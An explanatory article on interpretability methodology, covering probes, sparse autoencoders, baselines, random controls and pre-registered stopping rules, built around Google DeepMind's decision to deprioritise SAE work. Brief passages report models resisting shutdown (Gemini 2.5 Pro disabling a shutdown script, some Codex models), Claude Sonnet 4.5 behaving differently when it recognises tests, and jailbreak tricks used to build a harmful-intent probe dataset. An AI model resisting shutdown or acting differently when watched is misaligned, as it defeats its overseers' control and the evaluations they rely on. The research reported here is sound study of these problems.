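# Pre-registered stopping criteria and baselines in interpretability research

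## Probes, sparse autoencoders, baselines and stopping rules

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, which learn their abilities from data and whose developers mostly do not know how they work. In this field, a pre-registered stopping criterion is a written statement, dated before the results come in, of which result would end work on a method. A baseline is a simpler method for the same job, used for comparison with the new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard, under which people understand a network's mechanisms when they can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour or do something else useful, such as control it better. By that standard, a tool for looking inside networks ought to help with something, and researchers can measure how much it helps. Each tool also takes time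 and computing power, so its makers eventually have to decide whether to continue working on it.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), each list holds 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for the two larger Qwen models. Whatever the model has computed about a prompt, including whether the request looks dangerous, has to be somewhere in those lists, because the later layers have no other input.

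Examining activations one neuron at a time reveals little, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues, who discuss this problem, describe two ways around it. A researcher can start from a concept, such as harmfulness, and search the activations for it, or break the activations down into simpler parts and then ask what each part does.

A linear probe starts from a chosen concept, here whether a prompt is harmful. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight from the list w, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset b. If this score, w·x + b, is above a threshold, the probe flags the prompt. In a toy example, suppose the weights are (1.5, 0.5, −2), the offset is −1 and the threshold is zero. A prompt with activation (2, −1, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe flags it. A second prompt with activation (0.5, 1, 1) scores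 −1.75, so the probe classifies it as harmless.

A probe's weights come from training on examples that people have labelled. Tsatsos says this takes a few hundred examples, and running the finished probe takes one matrix multiplication per input. Both are very small requirements by the standards of the field, but a probe can only find concepts that somebody has already named and labelled examples of.

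Activations in this untouched form are "raw activations" or "raw features" in most of the literature.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the other route. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set, and it needs no labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used test suite for these tools, write the basic version in three lines:

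h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation x into a longer list h, with ReLU setting every negative entry to zero. The entries of h are called latents. The second line is the decoder, which builds an approximate copy x̂ of the activation by adding up one direction per active latent. The third line is the loss that training minimizes. It is the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the total size of the latents, weighted by the constant λ.

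Suppose each activation has two numbers and the SAE has four latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation x = (1.8, 2.5) with each direction and adds that latent's offset. With offsets of −2, −3, 0 and −0.08, the results are −0.2, −0.5, −1.8 and 3. ReLU sets the first three to zero, so only the fourth latent is active. The decoder returns 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which is 0.1 too low in the second number. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 for the squared error plus 0.3 for the sparsity penalty, or 0.31.

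The SAE could also have copied the activation perfectly by using the first two latents at 1.8 and 2.5, with zero error and a penalty of 0.43. So training favours the slightly less accurate copy that uses one latent. Researchers hope that a latent that can nearly reproduce an activation by itself will correspond to something a person can recognise. A researcher reads the texts on which the fourth latent is highest and, if they all concern explosives, calls it an explosives latent.

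Real SAEs are much larger. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per activation, and the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on it have between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. The average number of latents active at once, written L0, is usually between 20 and 200. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input. The learned set of directions is also called a "dictionary", and many papers call latents "features".

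### Marking a tool without an answer key

Researchers can score a probe against labels, but they can't score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the same way because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. They rely on stand-in measures instead. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that small gains on these measures lead researchers to accept new SAE designs, and later work builds on those designs, so a misleading measure can misdirect a lot of research.

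Explained variance is the simplest. It compares the SAE's average squared error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ total variance)

The fraction of variance explained is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so an error of 2 against a variance of 10 gives 0.8, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. A related measure, loss recovered, swaps the reconstruction into the running language model and checks how well the model still predicts the next word. But good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found good concepts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents, one active at a time, could assign a latent to every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly while explaining nothing.

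An automated interpretability score comes closer to measuring what people want. One language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new batch will activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions, so 17 correct out of 20 gives 0.85. The score applies to each latent separately, so a dictionary could score well and still lack the concept that a particular task requires.

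Sparse probing tests how well a small number of latents track a named concept. The researcher takes labelled texts, such as positive and negative reviews, finds the k latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, and trains a linear probe on those k alone. High accuracy with k = 1 would mean that a single latent tracks the concept well. Because this measure uses labels, it has the same limitation as an ordinary probe and covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

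The correct directions are known only in synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, train SAEs on the activations alone, and check which directions the SAEs recover. They present the benchmark as a lower bound. The artificial data satisfy the assumption underlying SAEs, that concepts correspond to directions, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is harder to interpret, because a real model may not fit the assumption as neatly.

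### AUROC

Most detection results in this field are reported as AUROC (AUC in some papers), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

For example, suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, with 0.4 against 0.6 as the exception, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

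Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one class is rare. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly if someone chooses a poor threshold for flagging prompts.

### One team, one decision

Suppose a team has trained a new dictionary on a chat model's activations and hopes to use it to detect harmful prompts. Its method is a sparse probe on the dictionary's latents. The test set should be one where the vocabulary does not give the answer away. XSTest, the set Tsatsos trains on, pairs prompts like "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so the alarming words turn up in both classes. The team gets these scores, all invented for the example:

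| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts only, no access to the model | 0.78 |
| Sparse probe on a dictionary with random weights | 0.86 |
| Sparse probe on the new dictionary | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.94 |
| Highest score the labels allow | 0.97 |

The word-count classifier and the raw-activation probe are both baselines. Outperforming the word-count classifier shows that the method picks up something beyond vocabulary, while outperforming the raw-activation probe shows that the dictionary adds something to the activations the team already had.

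The random dictionary is a random control, meaning the same method with its learned part replaced by random values. If it had also scored 0.91, the result could not be credited to training the dictionary. Chanin uses two such controls, one with random weights and one with random weights and a threshold tuned so that about as many latents are active as in the real SAE. Another kind of control randomises the network under study. The web release of the test suite *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) includes SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which test whether a score depends on anything the language model learned.

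The last row is the ceiling. Some of the labels will be wrong, and a detector that is right about every prompt will disagree with the wrong ones, so even a perfect method falls short of 1. (Some papers use the word for the score of a strong rival method instead.)

For one of their measures, Karvonen and colleagues put results on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best achievable score. On that scale, the new dictionary's score in the team's table depends heavily on the choice of baseline. It gets (0.91 − 0.78) ÷ (0.97 − 0.78), or about 0.68, against word counts, which looks like solid progress, but −1 against the raw probe.

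The team then needs a pass mark, the score or margin that counts as success. It might require a score 0.02 above the raw probe's on out-of-distribution data, meaning prompts from a source not used in training. A margin of 0.05 would be pointless here because the raw probe is only 0.03 below the ceiling.

This test is a gate if the team runs it on one small model first and trains dictionaries for the full-size model only after a pass. A stopping rule, or kill criterion, also specifies which result ends the work. For example, the team ends the project if dictionaries of two agreed sizes both fail the test.

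Pre-registration means writing down and dating the hypothesis, the prompts, how the team will tune each baseline, the pass mark, and what the team will do after each outcome, before anyone knows the results. This matters because, after seeing the 0.91, the team could drop a category of prompts that now looks badly labelled, switch from AUROC to accuracy, or try ten latents instead of five. Any of these changes might be sensible, but a team that looks for reasons to make them only after a disappointing score will usually find some.

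### Where advance stopping rules come from

Clinical trials have used stopping rules for decades. The FDA's guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) describes trials with planned interim analyses, in which investigators check the data so far against criteria they fixed beforehand. It cites standard statistical boundaries for stopping that date back to the late 1970s. A trial may stop early because the treatment clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely ever to show that it does. Stopping for the second reason, called futility, spares patients the risks of a drug that does not help them. Investigators must also plan the number of interim analyses, because each one is another opportunity for a false positive.

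Modern pre-registration outside medicine owes much to psychology. During the 2010s, a series of well-known findings failed to replicate, and psychologists realized how freely they had been choosing hypotheses and analyses after looking at the data. Many began filing their plans in public registries beforehand. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before data collection begins.

Researchers face less pressure to stop an interpretability project than a clinical trial, because continuing the project harms no patients and training one more sparse autoencoder costs far less than enrolling another few hundred people.

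### Fair baselines, pass marks and the commitment to stop

A team can use a fair baseline, set a pass mark beforehand or commit to stopping without doing the other two, though people often talk about all three as one virtue, rigour.

The team in the example could tune its raw-activation probe carefully but set no pass mark. The comparison would be fair, but the team would have no agreed way to decide whether a gap of 0.01 matters. It could also set a pass mark months ahead but compare the dictionary only with word counts. The dictionary would then pass easily, at 0.91 to 0.78, and setting the mark early would not have made the test any harder.

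The commitment to stop is the easiest one to leave out, and medical trial rules define it precisely. Under a binding futility rule, a trial that meets the criterion must stop. The FDA warns that if such a trial continues anyway, it will likely treat the trial as having failed to provide evidence that the drug works, whatever the final results. Under a nonbinding rule, the criterion is a guideline that the people running the trial may override after weighing everything else they know. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, generally recommends nonbinding rules because stopping decisions are rarely mechanical and may depend on safety or other data outside the main measure. It still calls for the rule to be specified and justified in advance.

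A research team can publish its pass mark in advance, miss it, and carry on without breaking any promise, unless it promised to stop. A team can also drop a method after weak results for good reasons that it did not write down beforehand. That decision may well be right, but it is not pre-registered.

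## The case for requiring a method to beat raw activations

The imaginary team's sparse probe scored 0.91, and a plain linear probe on the same activations scored 0.94. Many researchers would count that as a failure for the dictionary, at least on that task. They think a tool built on a network's activations should, on a task that people want done, outperform a good simple method that uses those activations directly. They argue this partly from information theory and partly because the field spent a long time improving SAEs without finding out whether they were useful.

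### Latents cannot add information

An SAE computes its latents from the activation and nothing else, so whatever the latents reveal about a prompt was already in the activation. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to the layers of a neural network. For an activation x, its latents h and a label y, it reads:

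I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A yes-or-no label such as "harmful" contains at most one bit. The encoder can preserve or lose the information the activation contains about the label, but it cannot add any.

In practice, encoders do lose some information. The toy SAE from earlier turns both (1.8, 2.5) and (1.4, 2.8) into the same single active latent with the value 3, because the fourth latent's dot product is 3.08 both times and the other three latents stay at zero. Someone who sees only the latents can't tell the two prompts apart, but a linear probe on the raw activations can, since weights of (−1, 1) give scores of 0.7 and 1.4. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the same problem in a real SAE with about 512,000 latents.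 That SAE keeps only the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero, which destroys some information, so the paper also tests probes on the values before that cut.

A classifier with unlimited data and computing power would therefore never do better from latents than from activations. Real classifiers have limits, so a learned representation can help by making the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The file's raw bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person needs to see the picture to recognize the danger. They also measured the effect in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. A linear probe got 99% of validation images wrong on the input image and 31% wrong near the end of the network, even though the later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the input does.

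Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear ones. H_V(y | x) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that any member of V can reach when it sees x, and H_V(y) is the lowest it can reach without x. Usable information is the difference:

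I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds, but if V is restricted, processing can increase it. Their example is decrypting an intercepted message, which adds no information in the ordinary sense but lets someone who cannot break the code read it.

An SAE could in principle do the same for a linear probe. Suppose a model represents three concepts in two-dimensional activations, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third concept at strength 1 gives the activation (0.6, 0.8). That point lies on the line between (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4), which are the activations for the first and second concepts alone at strength 1.4. A linear probe's score at a point between two others falls between their scores, so no linear probe can flag the third concept here without also flagging one of the other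 two. An encoder that keeps only the direction with the largest dot product identifies the concept correctly in all three cases.

The raw-activation probe is not an upper limit on what a learned method could achieve. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports experiments on artificial data with known directions, in which linear probes and SAEs both fail out of distribution once there are more concepts than dimensions. A slower procedure, which searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input, does better. The information argument supports a weaker claim, that if an SAE probe loses to a raw probe, then either the SAE has discarded something relevant or the probe makes poor use of what is left. In both cases a user would be better off with the activations.

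A representation can also add information to a baseline without beating it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. This representation would score lower than a plain word list, because ambiguity is rare, but it contains exactly the information the list lacks. The paper therefore trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtracts the first score from the second. For parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, the top layer's advantage over the word-level layer was 0.16 bits when the layers were probed separately and 0.20 bits with this method.

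For SAEs, the equivalent would be to give a probe both the raw activations and the latents. A dictionary whose latents do worse than raw activations on their own could still pass if adding them improved the probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods, and found no consistent gain.

Usable information also does not measure how many examples a probe needs to learn, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. A representation might help by letting a probe learn from less data, or by steering it away from accidental patterns so that it works better on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team bet on the second benefit.

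### Why the test should come early

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team explained their reasoning in a March 2025 post. They, like many others, had put much of their effort into SAEs, with no ground truth to check the results against. The most ambitious hope was that the latents would be the model's true concepts. By then they thought existing SAEs were far from achieving this, and they were not sure that a single true set of concepts exists.

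The remaining, more modest hope was that a rough picture of a model's internals might still be enough to debug strange failures or detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The team could not test those uses directly, but they reasoned that if SAEs will eventually be useful for such hard jobs, they should make something new possible now. So they compared SAEs with well-implemented simple methods on a present-day task that they could describe without reference to interpretability. They wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

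The requirement that the task be described without SAE concepts matters because the usual measures, such as explained variance, assess SAEs by their own criteria. Someone who has never heard of latents can ask whether a detector catches harmful prompts, and simple methods can compete on that task.

The step from "useful eventually" to "useful for something today" is the weakest in the argument. It works if usefulness grows gradually as the tool improves. A researcher who thinks that a partial decomposition of a network is nearly worthless, and a complete one transformative, has no reason to expect early benefits and won't be persuaded by their absence. Smith and colleagues were pessimistic that anyone could fix all the flaws that keep current SAEs from providing a complete decomposition, so they thought the gradual case was the one worth testing.

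### The harmful-intent test

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the prompt's wording tricked the model into complying. The team expected linear probes to do better on familiar data, because a probe learns from labels and an SAE does not. They predicted that SAEs might do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents can fit fewer accidental patterns than a dense probe, which uses every number in the activation.

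They trained on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets, after removing formatting differences that would have given the answer away. Their out-of-distribution set included prompts that look toxic but are harmless, internal chats, and harmful requests from AdvBench. They made both sets harder by adding text to some of the harmful prompts. Some got jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Others got instructions that made the request innocent but left the alarming text in place, such as asking how many words the text contains.

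They kept some of these tricks out of training. The training data included four jailbreaks, among them a role-play scene and a string of odd characters found by automated search. Two others appeared only in the out-of-distribution set. The training data also included requests for word counts and instructions to ignore one item in a list, while the out-of-distribution set had requests for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words. Where they had versions of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones. The final dataset had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution.

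The probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with about nine billion parameters. That layer gave the most reliable results. A probe can read one chosen token or take the highest value across the whole prompt. Taking the highest value was generally best, but reading the marker at the end of the user's turn worked about as well.

The first SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, and they did badly. The team suspected that these SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so it trained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it. Both kinds beat the originals and performed about equally well. Neither resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning nor adding the harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data made a clear difference. The team used fine-tuned SAEs for the main results because they were the quickest to make.

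The linear probe on raw activations was close to perfect everywhere. Probes on a single SAE latent were much worse and could not even fit the training data. Fine-tuned SAEs had better single latents, some of them close to the linear probe but still below it. The team then let the sparse probes use 2 to 50 latents, chosen in two ways that gave similar results. Most of the gap closed from about five latents upward, and with about 20 the probes could fit the training data. They also did well on new examples of the same kind, but clearly worse out of distribution, where the linear probe still did well, which was the opposite of the prediction. Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap.

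The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation to find out whether the sparse probes failed because they used too few latents or because the SAE had lost information. The dense probes can use everything the SAE preserves.

| | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
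| Score lost when probing the Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Score lost when probing the fine-tuned reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, probes lost almost no performance when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of raw activations. On unfamiliar data, the loss with Gemma Scope was more than 25 times as large, and fine-tuning reduced it by only about a fifth. If these losses are in AUROC, like the linear probe's scores, then the probe on the original reconstruction ranks about one pair of prompts in twenty incorrectly, against about one in a thousand for the probe on raw activations. The limit on the number of latents can't explain this, since these probes had none. The SAE had discarded something that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

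The probe's near-perfect score may not fully hold on other prompts. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) also found harmful intent easy to read from activations, with AUROC above 0.9 for linear probes on both familiar and held-out data. But Tsatsos found that, on an independent prompt set, probes of this kind flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, which AUROC would not show. This doesn't improve the SAEs' standing against the linear probe, since both were tested on the same prompts. However, a baseline of 0.999 leaves almost no room for another method to score higher.

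### From the result to the decision

Smith and colleagues called their probing result disheartening, but said it was not enough on its own to make them change direction. They were also influenced by other groups' negative results with SAEs from around the same time. Kantamneni and colleagues had reported their probing result, and Farrell and colleagues had found that SAEs gave no advantage in making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Using their AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues had found that simpler methods were better at steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

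SAEs had some successes, but those with clear baselines tended to come from unusual settings. In one, researchers used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a concept simple enough for an SAE to capture easily. The team argued that any single failure is weak evidence, because nobody knows yet which tasks suit SAEs. If SAEs were a big step forward, though, it should not be so hard to find a convincing task on which they win. SAEs also had known faults, such as latents that fail to activate on many examples of the concept they supposedly represent.

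So the team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment". It moved to comparing models with one another and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool, partly because they had helped it find faults in its own dataset. It said it might return to fundamental SAE research if there were an important and tractable new direction or significant progress on the core problems. Newer designs have not clearly met either condition. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports an SAE that beats other SAEs on SAEBench but improves on them only marginally on the 113 probing datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues.

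The team had some parts of a pre-registered test before it saw the result, namely a hypothesis, a baseline and a task chosen to suit SAEs. But it published no dated plan, numerical margin or stopping rule. It described success as beating the baseline, or "even just coming close while being non-trivially different".

The team described the remaining gap for sparse probes with five or more latents as small. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wrote in an exchange with Marks after the post appeared that he would have been happy with a close second place, but that the gap between SAEs and probes was major. Both descriptions can be fair, since the gap was small on familiar prompts and larger on unfamiliar ones. But a colleague who wanted to continue could have cited the same plots to argue that the SAEs had come close. Writing down beforehand how large a gap was acceptable, particularly on the out-of-distribution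 set, would have prevented that argument.

The team also changed its SAEs partway through because the first results were disappointing. This makes the conclusion more believable, since the SAEs still lost after the change. If they had won on the second attempt, a sceptical reader would have wanted to know how many attempts the team was prepared to make. The team made its decision to stop public and explained it unusually well, but had not pre-registered it.

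### What one failure can show

Smith and colleagues questioned their own test at length. They wrote that a probe can learn random noise in the training examples, accidental patterns that hold only in the training data, or the real signal. Noise is not a problem with enough data, and both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new examples from the same source. So the difference out of distribution had to come from how well each kind learns the real signal rather than accidental patterns. The team had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have a latent or small group of latents for each, which a sparse probe would easily find.

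Any part of this argument could be wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of latents, even in a perfect SAE. That could be a deep problem for SAEs, since people want to detect exactly such concepts, or it could just mean that "harmful" is a fuzzy word whose meaning depends on the labeller. The team found the second explanation hard to reconcile with how well the linear probe generalised. Alternatively, the concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned its parts badly or lack some of them, which better training could fix. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, in which case using few latents gives no protection against them. Removing the misleading latents might then help, although the team had already removed some of the patterns behind them by cleaning its data, which benefited both kinds of probe.

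It guessed that several of these were true at once. In hindsight, it was much less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If a perfect SAE might lose, a loss is weaker evidence about whether a given SAE is any good, though it is still evidence about whether to use one as a detector.

The team also worried more broadly about relying on single tasks, because it had a technique and was looking for problems to suit it. One success might be cherry-picked, one failure might be bad luck, and even several successes might not justify training the SAEs.

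A commenter under the post by Smith and colleagues thought the comparison was unfair because the model might use a concept that almost, but not exactly, matches what the benchmark's labellers call harmful. A linear probe learns the labellers' concept because it trains on their labels, while an SAE, if it works, would learn the model's. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do next instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of whether SAEs reveal how the model thinks, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a filter for harmful prompts, because that person needs the labellers' concept.

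The same commenter made a strong form of the information argument, claiming that latents are basically linear, so a sparse probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. The example with three concepts in two dimensions shows that this goes too far, because the encoder switches latents off nonlinearly. The claim is still a good enough rough description of what happened on this task.

### When a simple baseline wins

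Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with the team about what its experiment tested. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, sparse probes on its latents might generalise no better than dense probes. He thought the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That idea is about interpretability in general, and he had seen no strong reason to expect it to be true here. He therefore took the result as evidence about the limits of interpretability as much as about SAEs.

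Marks then asked what people should conclude when a simple baseline does well on a task where SAEs had looked impressive. They might conclude that the task was easier than it seemed, so the SAE's earlier success was weaker evidence for SAEs. They might also conclude that fewer tasks need interpretability at all, which makes the whole field matter less. Marks thought the right mix of these conclusions depends on the kind of baseline.

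One of Marks's examples was an auditing game, in which teams try to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Ordinary semantic search through the training data was a good baseline there, and Marks counted that almost entirely against the need for interpretability. In another case, linear probes matched SAEs at spotting accidental patterns in datasets. He considered that use of a probe arguably interpretability too, so the result shifted some credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. But he counted a linear probe as an ordinary non-interpretability method when it is trained only to classify prompts and nobody examines the direction it finds. By that standard, the harmful-intent result should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole.

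Nanda accepted that his team could have chosen better tasks. He said he changed his mind because failed applications, known defects and rather contrived successes had accumulated, and that people on the team disagreed about how much the probing result alone should count. But he maintained that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's co-authors, wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

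A stopping rule has to specify in advance what a failure would count against, because "the method failed" can refer to one SAE design, to SAEs in general, or to the idea of building classifiers out of readable parts. Smith and colleagues stopped work on SAEs in general. According to Marks, the evidence also called for some change to the broader idea of building classifiers out of readable parts. Neither side had said beforehand which of these a failure on this task would count against.

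Marks also described a test he would accept as fair, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and chooses which ones the classifier may use. This lets an SAE benefit from the one thing it offers that raw activations do not, which is that people can read its parts. Requiring only that an SAE probe score higher than a raw probe, with nobody looking at the latents, leaves that advantage untested.

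### The working method of December 2025

Nine months after the SAE decision, Google DeepMind's team published its general approach to choosing and ending projects in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It includes a blunt review of 2024, much of which the team had spent on SAEs. The team had worked on getting closer reconstructions at a given sparsity, but later thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation. A perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but nobody knew how to interpret an error that had shrunk but was still not zero.

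In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda said that things improved when the team started asking what it could do with the technique. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations when researchers did not know what was happening inside a model, but they did worse than linear probes and steering when researchers already had a concept they wanted to detect or change. The post mentions one partial exception, work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though not on English text alone.

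Google DeepMind's team starts from a North Star, its term for a meaningful goal on the way to making advanced AI go well. Usually nobody can test that goal yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks it. They check a proxy by asking whether success on it would really make them believe they had moved closer to the goal, and if not, they need a different task. Marks and others had long used the similar phrase "downstream task", but the team preferred "proxy" as a reminder that the task is not the goal itself and can diverge from it.

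One example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate was 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. This was the best method they had, and it needed only one pair of prompts. SAEs did not beat it, despite years of work on them in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

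This is a broader form of the raw-activation standard. Researchers should first try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated methods only when these fail. The team followed its own advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time, so they didn't need a tool that looks inside the network. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction, so the explanation may not cover other models.

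Google DeepMind wants researchers to begin with a good proxy task on which the standard methods have fallen short, find out why, and then build a new method and compare it with the standard ones. An elaborate method is still welcome if it outperforms them. An SAE project that followed this order would test a linear probe on the task before training a large dictionary.

For projects that start from curiosity, the team recommends setting a time limit in advance, which it calls a time-box. The team itself aims for two weeks. During that time researchers can follow whatever interests them, though they should stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end they look, ideally with someone from outside the project, for an objective task that confirms they have found something real. If they can't find one, they should move on. They may extend the time-box once, by a fixed amount.

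Committing to a date resembles a stopping rule, but unlike pre-registration, it lets researchers choose the test afterwards. Google DeepMind says it is fine to fit the proxy task to the findings. The deadline keeps a project from drifting for months, but choosing the test afterwards lets a team search for one that its results happen to pass. The main safeguard is that the test must not be in interpretability's own terms. For example, a latent whose top examples seem to concern testing is weak evidence that a model notices tests. The evidence is better if researchers steer with a vector built from prompts about tests and the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

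The deadline is not firm either. In reply to the objection that breakthroughs take longer than two weeks, the team said readers could treat it as a check-in and continue if they saw signs of progress, as long as they consciously decided to. In clinical trials this would be called a nonbinding rule, but it lacks the criterion that the ICH draft would have investigators specify beforehand.

The objection about breakthroughs has some force. A commenter under the post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. People on the team disagree about how much open-ended work the field needs. They answer that some researchers should do it, but that too many are drawn to it because it is the most enjoyable kind of work.

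The post also describes a project that does not fit the rule. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind praises as unusually good at exploration, supervised research on what makes up a chat model's assistant persona. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to capture the persona. Only then did they turn it into measurable tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak. A limit of two weeks with a single two-week extension might have ended the project too soon. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can afford looser limits because the team sees new models before almost anyone else and has good judgement about which threads to follow, but it does not expect this to apply to most readers. Researchers who run out of time must decide whether it applies to them, and the post's main advice is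 to talk to someone outside the project.

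## The case for testing against random controls first

Google DeepMind's team judged sparse autoencoders by whether they beat a linear probe on a task people care about. Before anyone discusses how useful a method is or what its latents mean, other researchers want evidence that its score depends on something the network learned. They test this by running the method on random numbers. The imaginary team's dictionary scored 0.91 on harmful prompts, but a dictionary with random weights scored 0.86. Guessing gets 0.5, so the random dictionary accounts for 0.36 of the 0.41 by which the real one beat guessing. Training the dictionary can account for only the remaining 0.05.

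### What a random control can establish

If a score measures what the learned part contributes, randomizing that part should lower it. If the score barely moves, it came from somewhere else, such as the input text, the number of latents to choose from, or the labelled examples that a probe trained on. A score like that can't show that the original part had learned anything.

A random control tests a different claim depending on what the researcher randomises. Besides the dictionary or the network under study, they can randomise the labels to measure how much a probe can learn from its training examples, whatever the activations contain.

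A score that stays high after randomisation doesn't prove that the dictionary is bad, because the measure may be too lenient to separate good dictionaries from bad ones. A drop in the score shows that the learned part matters, though the researcher's description of that part could still be wrong.

Random controls are also a poor test of usefulness. The imaginary team's dictionary beats its random version but still loses to the raw-activation probe. A random dictionary could even be useful. In the earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions, an encoder with enough random directions that kept only the strongest one would probably separate the concepts without any training. Someone could use that encoder to filter harmful prompts, but not to support a claim that a particular latent is the model's concept of danger.

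### Saliency maps and control tasks

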